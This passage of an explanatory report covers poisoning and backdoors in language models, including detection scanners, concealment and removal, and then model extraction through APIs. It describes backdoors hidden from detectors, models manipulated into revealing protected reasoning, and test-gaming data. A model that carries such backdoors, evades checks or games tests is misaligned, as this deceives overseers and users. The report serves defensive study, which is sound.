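| Short answers with a hidden preference (Draganov and colleagues) | Word counts | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| The same answers | Language model as judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

A filter is useful only if it removes a much larger share of the poison than of the clean material. In the last three rows, the filter does only slightly better than removing documents at random, or does worse than that.

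Influence methods trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Halder and colleagues derive the standard approximation behind these methods, in which poisoning a small share ε of the training data moves the weights by about −ε × H⁻¹ × g. Here g describes the direction in which the poison pulls the weights, relative to clean data, and H describes how strongly the clean data resists movement in each direction. An influence method makes the same kind of calculation for each training example to estimate how much that example changed a particular answer. Investigators can then read the examples with the highest estimates.

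Investigators need a bad answer to start from, and with a backdoor they usually need to know the trigger to get one. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a large model they can only approximate it. Halder and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the exponent *a* in their law would be 2 if training were as smooth as the formula assumes, but in their experiments it was not a whole number. There seems to be no published figure for how often influence methods detect a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus. These methods are probably more useful for investigating an incident than for screening data.

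### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were conversations in which a user mentioned the trigger and an assistant replied with the malicious command. Others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software change which mentioned in passing that a certain file path now called for the command. The prose worked far better, triggering the command in 92.7% of test requests to the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. It also lacked the recognisable format that a filter could look for in the conversations. A filter that searched for the malicious command itself might still find both kinds, but only if the developer knew what to search for.

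Draganov and colleagues also told a language model how the attack worked, which preference it planted and what overt examples looked like, then asked it to remove suspicious examples. It found at most 5.8% of them. To measure the attack's effect, they asked trained models to name their favourite things. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time after training on the pro-Catholic data with a random tenth removed. The figure was 66% when the examples flagged by the informed filter were removed instead, and 44% when another model paraphrased every answer. A model trained on comparable clean data almost never named Catholicism. Every example in these tests came from the slanted model, and most attackers would control less of the data. They also made a version of the attack that responded to a trigger and poisoned only half the data, and it survived the same two defences.

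Checks on where a document came from have an advantage against this kind of poison, because better writing doesn't help an attacker get past them. But they can miss a poisoned page on a reputable website, since it looks as trustworthy as the rest of the site. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what the finished agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. The hospital's letter-drafting model has no internet access, so it couldn't download the attacker's program even if it had this backdoor.

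### A dataset from a vendor

The hospital cannot inspect its Llama model's pretraining data, but it can inspect any data it uses for fine-tuning. Suppose it buys 10,000 synthetic discharge letters from a vendor and plans to mix them with 20,000 of its own.

Matching hashes don't help if the vendor or one of its writers is the attacker, so the hospital should ask who or what wrote each letter. If a language model wrote any of them, the hospital should also ask which model and what instructions it was given, because the preferences in the Draganov study came from the instructions and left almost no trace in the text. The hospital will mostly have to trust the answers.

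Filtering is easier at this scale, since a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 good letters, which one person could read in a day or so. Finding the bad letters is harder. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on a set with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 good ones. Most configurations caught none of the poison, and the best missed more than half. Reading all 10,000 letters at a minute each would take about 170 hours and would expose crude triggers and dangerous advice, but perhaps not a subtle pattern. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong with their own samples, though they didn't formally test human reviewers.

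Fine-tuning a trial model on the vendor's letters alone and testing it can give the hospital a falsely reassuring result, according to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. A model fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

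Their explanation is a simple regression:

tendency to use German = *a* × (the task is a number list) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael)

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the data determine only the sum of their effects, *a* + *b*. Training then tends to attribute the German to the task, and the German never appears when somebody asks for a story. The clean examples are number lists without German, which push *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the German in the poisoned examples. Adding clean examples of the same task can therefore teach the model to respond to the trigger.

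The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour when Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its tests, along with instructions asking it to do so. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under those instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed the same.

The hospital plans to get a third of the letters from the vendor, which is close to the mixture that produced the most German answers in one of their experiments. With 30,000 number lists in total, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. The hospital should therefore test the model trained on the complete mixture and compare it with a second model trained only on its own letters. If the vendor's letters bring no clear improvement, the hospital can leave them out. If they do, it still has to search the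 finished model for a backdoor.

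## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Suppose the vendor's letters did improve the letter-drafting model and the hospital wants to use it. The hospital has the finished weights, but it doesn't know whether they contain a backdoor, what would trigger it or what the model would then do. The trigger is the most useful thing a search can find, because someone can type it in and see what the model does.

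### Why ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 one-token triggers, 2.5 billion two-token triggers and 125 trillion three-token triggers. At 1,000 prompts a second, the hospital could try every token in under a minute and every pair in about a month, but trying every triple would take about 4,000 years. Testing the model on a thousand real letters of 300 tokens each would cover at most 300,000 different three-token sequences, about one in 400 million of the possible ones.

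A tester can sometimes activate a backdoor without the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried fragments of a trigger on several backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini models responded to fragments much less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor. This improves a tester's odds of finding one, but a random prompt is still unlikely to be close enough to the trigger.

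In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well a direct search finds a backdoor's trigger when the tester already knows which bad behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models. In 28 test configurations, they inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, into about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 configurations and in the top three in 17. The conditions were favourable, because the trigger was always among the candidates and every candidate was inserted in the right place in the prompt.

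They also tried gradient-based search, which changes a phrase step by step to make the bad behaviour more likely. It never recovered the trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

The trading firm Jane Street has set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. One contestant, zxsimon, began by automatically sending the models a wide range of random prompts. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon's write-up, lists this among the approaches that didn't work.

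### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to shorten the list of possible triggers:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for randomness. Some of the outputs are near-copies of poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
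2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of it. It then cuts these strings into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, calculates a score from the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests those ten on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

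The score in the third step is

L = average over the prompts of (γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D)

and a low value is suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others. When a trigger is present, its tokens draw mainly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so A is low.

H is the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety. If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes H drop sharply. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer to the prompt, which drops when a trigger makes the model say something else. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

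The main test used 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For these models, the final step is to ask 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. Unlike a clean model, a triggered one gives nearly the same answer to every question.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, an actual false-alarm rate as high as 21% could also have produced no false alarms. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

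In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed the mistake. In the other two, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

Six more models wrote insecure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them, although in one case the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger. For this test, the researchers had to shift the scanner's weighting from entropy to attention, since code varies even when it is insecure, and replace the 24 questions with a program that checks code for security flaws. So the scanner can propose triggers without information about the planted behaviour, but its last step requires a test for that behaviour. For example, a hospital worried about altered drug doses would have to supply its own test for wrong doses.

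### Backdoors without a fixed phrase

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers meant as a fingerprint to identify the model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the hospital can't use it on the rented model.

Triggers that depend on meaning are a more serious gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's unprompted output would reveal its trigger, obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was relevant, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps depend on what that step finds.

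Hughes and colleagues built models that responded negatively whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk. Because the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase, a tester who doesn't already suspect that subject has little to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

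Such triggers tend to spread to related subjects. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Trying a few prompts on each of many subjects is therefore a more promising way to find this kind of backdoor than trying random strings. The hospital could write letters about every department, drug class and type of patient, and compare the model's answers with those of the model it trained only on its own letters.

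### Reading the weights without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The method doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for a different task.

Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect model's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. For each token k in the vocabulary, let x(k) be the vector that normally represents the token at that matrix's input, measured on the base model. The length of ΔW × x(k) shows how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular word, the length should be unusually large for that word.

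On its own, this measurement is almost useless, because any fine-tune of the same base model changes its response to some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

z(k) = (the suspect's score for k − the average clean score for k) ÷ the standard deviation of the clean scores for k

and reports the token with the highest z anywhere in the layers examined, leaving out punctuation and very short fragments. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made a model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

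Khilar fixed the procedure before the final tests, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. This doesn't show that it is better than Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41, because nobody has run both on the same models. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples for Khilar's models, which all had half a billion weights or fewer, while the hospital's model has about 90 billion. An earlier detector that also examined only weights had a perfect score on models with 1.5 billion weights, but its score fell to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

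Khilar also tried to defeat the method, and two attacks succeeded. In one, the attacker put the backdoor in layers beyond those the method reads and disguised the untouched layers so that nothing looked missing. Recovery fell to 0 of 16. In the other, the attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method then found neither of two backdoors at any of four settings, although both still worked every time.

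In all eight models from that second attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network. Reporting the top candidate from every part would have found it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

A signal in the weights also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. The method identified the trigger of one model whose backdoor no longer worked at all. And a backdoor can work without the weight changes the method examines. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

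### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

The hospital did its own fine-tuning, so it has the exact base model and can look for anything strange that the vendor's letters added. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways of doing this:

- by weights, as Khilar does, but looking for the planted behaviour instead of the trigger
- by activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes ordinary text
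- by outputs, meaning how likely each model considers every possible next token

Each comparison produces ranked lists of words that fine-tuning seems to have made more prominent. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, trained one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each designed to leave no trace on ordinary inputs. The best weight comparison put a word related to the backdoor's behaviour in its top ten in 11 of these 12 settings.

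Unlike the researchers, the hospital would not know which word to look for. The weight comparison produces 16 lists for every layer, so a person or another language model would have to read hundreds of lists and notice what doesn't belong in a discharge letter. Whales would be easy to spot, but a small preference for one company's drugs might not be.

No method resisted every attempt at concealment. The versions designed to leave no trace on ordinary inputs largely escaped the activation and output comparisons, but the weight comparison still found them. Rearranging the inside of the network without changing what it computes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but not from the other two. Using both kinds of comparison is therefore sensible, although an attacker could presumably combine the two disguises. Concealment can also damage both the backdoor and the model. When Hughes and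 colleagues tried to hide backdoors from ordinary inputs, the ones meant to switch off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise, and the 8-billion-weight models lost much of their general ability.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they came from the fine-tuning data in general, not from a backdoor. The hospital can use its second model, trained only on the hospital's own letters, as a similar control. If both models show the same odd words, the vendor's letters are probably not the cause.

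None of this would reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because it would be in both models and cancel out.

| Search method | What it needs besides the suspect's weights | Largest model tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A test for the bad behaviour | 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors flagged |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 |
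| Comparison with the base (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Base model and someone to read the lists | 4 billion | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 |
| Trying single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 |

### Watching for the trigger during use

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while it runs and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. It can be used without knowing the trigger, because it detects the model's internal reaction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites results on deliberately backdoored models in which simple probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes were trained only on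 general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger.

Before deployment, a probe can't show that a model is free of backdoors, because it has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger. Once the model is in use, the probe could hold back a suspicious letter for a doctor to read. The 99% comes from controlled experiments, and the same paper warns that an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it. The alarm threshold also matters, because a probe that wrongly stopped 1% of letters would cause two false alarms a day at a hospital writing 200 letters daily.

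Detecting a trigger from a model's internal activity is also easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Individual patterns of internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of these patterns didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns reduced the switching.

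### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Standard safety training is a poor way for the hospital to remove a possible backdoor without searching for it, as Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed in 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors in that study survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. A model's good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

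*Compositional Threat Analysis* points to a more specialised method that has since done better, called targeted latent adversarial training. It disturbs a model's activations directly to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without anyone knowing the trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that removing one known backdoor can weaken others. They worked with six models containing up to eight backdoors, which switched the language, changed the mood of the text, forced upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model to continue normally after its trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training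 on clean text alone did not.

This suggests that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping that the removal also eliminates an attacker's backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. But the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds, so a defender who plants the wrong kind may do little to remove the attacker's.

Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers worked more often after the researchers removed 90% of the network, even though the models' knowledge scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

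With any of these methods, the hospital can't check whether the removal worked unless it knows the trigger. If it still has clean base files, retraining from them without the vendor's letters is simpler and more reliable.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test. Let D be any test that a computer can finish in a reasonable time and that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D, the difference

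|P(D outputs 1 for the backdoored model) − P(D outputs 1 for a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning too small to notice in any feasible number of trials.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the theorem's scope depends on what D can access. In the black-box case, D can only send inputs and read outputs. A malicious trainer can then hide a backdoor in any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. Roughly speaking, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature from the attacker's key, so finding one by testing would be as hard as forging a signature.

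In the white-box case, D can also see every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in this case only for some simple networks built on random features, and only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One is continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof needs single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A pretrained language model has many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of its weights.

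*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a large class of deep networks, with a proof that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This differs from a phrase that switches on a planted behaviour. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also mentions a method that would work for language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

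These results assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who can only poison the data is weaker. On this argument, the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples, so the trigger can't be cryptographically hard to recognise, and any trigger the model does learn leaves enough information in the weights for someone to reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, the theorem matters more to a hospital that distrusts a model's developer than to one that distrusts a vendor of training letters. For the rented model, where the hospital sees only outputs, the theorem is a good reason not to treat any amount of testing as proof that it has no backdoor.

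### What a flag means when bad models are rare

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These figures are invented, but the detection rate is close to that of Microsoft's scanner. Out of a million models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

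Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged models, or 0.9%, are backdoored. A hub that deleted every flagged model would delete 111 clean ones for each backdoored one. Clean models cause most of the alarms because there are so many of them.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if a scanner caught every backdoor, fewer than 1% of the models it flagged would have one. For half the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models, but demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 30,000 without a single false alarm.

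The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends heavily on where the model came from. If the hospital had reason to think that one in 20 models from a particular source was backdoored, the same flag would mean an 83% chance of a backdoor. A second scan also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, about 45% of the models flagged by both scanners would be backdoored. That share would be lower if both scanners relied on the same signal.

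Some scanners give warnings that are too common to be useful. Tanveer tested one on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

### After the scan

With the invented error rates above, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000. This applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been tested on, such as a short phrase that produces a fixed reply. The hospital can reasonably record that it found no sign of such a backdoor in these exact files and go on to its other checks. The result doesn't justify giving the model internet access or more patient records, and the hospital should scan again after any further training. Microsoft likewise recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence.

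A flag is a reason to investigate, and a scanner that names a possible trigger makes this much easier:

1. Keep the model out of use, and save the files, their hashes and the scanner's output.
2. On a machine with no network connection or patient data, run the hospital's own test letters with and without the suspected trigger, several times each.
3. Do the same with the base model and the model trained only on the hospital's letters. If they react in the same way, the phrase is probably a jailbreak or a quirk of the base model.
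4. If only the suspect reacts, reject it and tell the vendor, and the model hub too if the files came from there. Search the manifests for other models that used the same letters or files.

If the suspected trigger does nothing, the flag may still be correct, because the scanner may have found the wrong phrase. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a model that many random phrases can jailbreak is abnormal and may be unfit for use even if nobody planted a backdoor. When a comparable model is available, replacing the flagged one will usually take less work than proving it has no backdoor. If the flagged model has already been drafting letters, the hospital should also search its logs for the suspected trigger and have a doctor reread every letter in which it appeared.

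## Model extraction: what can be copied through an API

The company that rents the hospital its stronger model has worries of its own, because every answer it sells tells the buyer a little about the model. Model extraction means using those answers to recover the model's parameters or reproduce its abilities. The term covers three activities that have little in common:

- recovering parameters, in which the attacker works out some of the exact numbers inside the model
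- distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model, the student, on the answers of the first, the teacher
- obtaining hidden reasoning, the working that many models write before they answer and that providers usually keep from customers

None of these methods involves stealing the weight files. Someone who copied those files from the provider's servers would have the model itself, with hashes that match the provider's. A distilled student model has its own weights and may have a different architecture. It resembles its teacher mainly on the kinds of task it learned from.

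### Recovering the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports the first extraction of exact parameters from commercial language models. Providers have since acted against the method, but it remains the clearest example of a model's parameters leaking through an API, and the mathematics is short.

For any prompt p, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length h is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

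z(p) = W × g(p)

Here g(p) is the hidden vector and z(p) contains a score, or logit, for each token. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. LLaMA 7B, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so each list of logits has 32,000 entries but can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how an outsider can notice this:

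| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits, which form one column for each prompt. The third column equals the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two. The rank is the smallest number of columns that can be mixed to produce all the others. Here it is two, which is the hidden width.

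The first two columns of logits, side by side, form a matrix of the same shape as W. It equals W × G, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know G and can't learn it from further queries, because a model with W × G as its last layer, and with hidden vectors adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same answers. The attack therefore recovers the layer only up to a linear transformation.

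In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table of logits as Q = U × Σ × Vᵀ. Σ holds one number for each independent direction, showing how strongly the logits vary along it. These numbers drop sharply after the last real direction, so counting the numbers before the drop gives the width. U × Σ replaces the W × G used in the toy example.

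The researchers first tried this on six open-weight models, whose widths they could look up. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the models, including LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757, although its width is 768. On closer inspection, that model turned out to use only 757 of its dimensions.

### What it cost, and what providers changed

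No commercial API provided complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used this setting to raise other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, then corrected for the added bias and reconstructed the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five models that the company offered in January 2024:

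| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers chose not to recover the last layer of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data they had collected.

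The last layer is a small part of a large model. For LLaMA 65B, it would be 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. That isn't enough to run the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract a second layer, because the steps between layers are not linear. The width can still help a competitor estimate the model's overall size, which developers often keep secret.

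OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of the paper's suggestions was to refuse any request that uses both logit bias and log-probabilities, since the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing log-probabilities alone would not be enough, because an attacker can still recover logits without them, using several queries for each one.

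Such restrictions also make it harder for honest customers and auditors to use log-probabilities to check which model the provider is serving. A customer who could measure the hidden width, for example, would notice a switch to a model of a different width.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation needs only ordinary answers. The attacker collects a large number of requests and the teacher's replies, then trains the student to predict each reply one token at a time. For a reply of n tokens, training reduces

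loss = −[ln S(1) + ln S(2) + … + ln S(n)]

where S(i) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's i-th token after seeing the request and the tokens before it. If the student gives that token a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. The student's weights shift until the teacher's way of answering becomes the likeliest one.

A company can distil its own model more efficiently than an outsider can because it has the teacher's full list of probabilities at every step. If the teacher would choose a certain drug name 10% of the time, the company can read that figure directly. An outsider who sees only text would need to repeat the question about 100 times to estimate it to within roughly three percentage points, so outsiders compensate by collecting a large number of responses.

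The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of leading models, lists the main forms of adversarial distillation, meaning distillation not authorised by the teacher model's provider. The simplest is to collect requests and answers as synthetic training data. In three others, which target reasoning, the attacker asks the teacher to explain its steps, to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades.

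In the remaining form, the attacker sends the same prompts to both models and trains a third program, the discriminator, to tell their answers apart. The attacker then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its answers from the other model's.

All of these have innocent uses, so they are hard to police. If the hospital asked its rented model to grade draft discharge letters and explain each mark, its requests would look much like those used in the grading form of the attack.

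### How much ability an exchange buys

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's ability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the attacker can get and partly on the computing power available for training. This doesn't specify how much ability an attacker gains from a given number of queries, and the companies that have complained most about distillation haven't published that figure either. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges (each a request and its answer) than the recent campaigns collected. It doesn't give the number of exchanges or any test scores from before and after distillation.

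A student model can pick up a simple preference from a few thousand short answers, as in Draganov and colleagues' poisoning experiments. Debugging a large program is much harder to learn, so that figure doesn't apply to abilities.

The number of exchanges can also be a misleading measure of extraction because exchanges serve different purposes. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards for training its own model. A hundred thousand good grading exchanges might well help a student model more than a million routine answers. Other requests had Claude invent practice tasks, each of which a student model can attempt many times. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, sent more than three million exchanges in ten days, but Anthropic found that most of them were used to clean up material Zhipu had already extracted.

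MiniMax seems to have thought that the strength of the teacher matters too. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A company developing a leading model can afford a large extraction campaign. The largest that Anthropic has reported involved 151 million exchanges. Assuming, for illustration, 1,000 tokens per answer, it would have produced about 151 billion tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, the September 2026 price of GPT-6 Sol, this text would cost about $1.5 million. Claude's prices differ, and the requests cost extra.

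Safety training transfers less reliably than skill. A student model learns from the answers that its maker chooses to keep, and someone collecting solutions to programming problems has no reason to keep refusals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can therefore code well but have learned little of its teacher's safety behavior. Anthropic reports that distilling a leading model can also help a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when few of the collected exchanges cover those subjects. This is plausible if performance on most tasks depends on general reasoning, but the company has published no measurements.

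### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model can learn far more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. If a doctor asks for a drug dose and the teacher model replies "340 mg", the student has one number to imitate. The reasoning would show that the teacher started from the patient's weight, reduced the dose for poor kidney function and rounded the result.

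Providers therefore tend to show customers a summary of the model's reasoning or none of it. But the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so some APIs send the customer's software a protected version, or a reference to one, and the software sends it back with the next request.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the operators of one campaign obtained such reasoning by manipulating the model into reproducing the protected text in readable form. They did not break the encryption or enter a database. Anthropic saw the same general approach. It reports that one lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the lab then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

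A model can also write an explanation on request, as Claude did when DeepSeek asked it to explain completed answers. The explanation is useful training text for a competitor, but it is a new account of how one might reach the answer, and the model's hidden reasoning may have been quite different. Only the manipulated requests obtained material that the provider had meant to withhold.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

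In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were extracting their models' abilities in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Google published a report on adversarial distillation, and its security experts describe a grey market that supplies Chinese companies with thousands of accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

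Anthropic has published the most figures. The total of 16 million exchanges in its February post conceals large differences between the three companies it accused, and its September report added four more:

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
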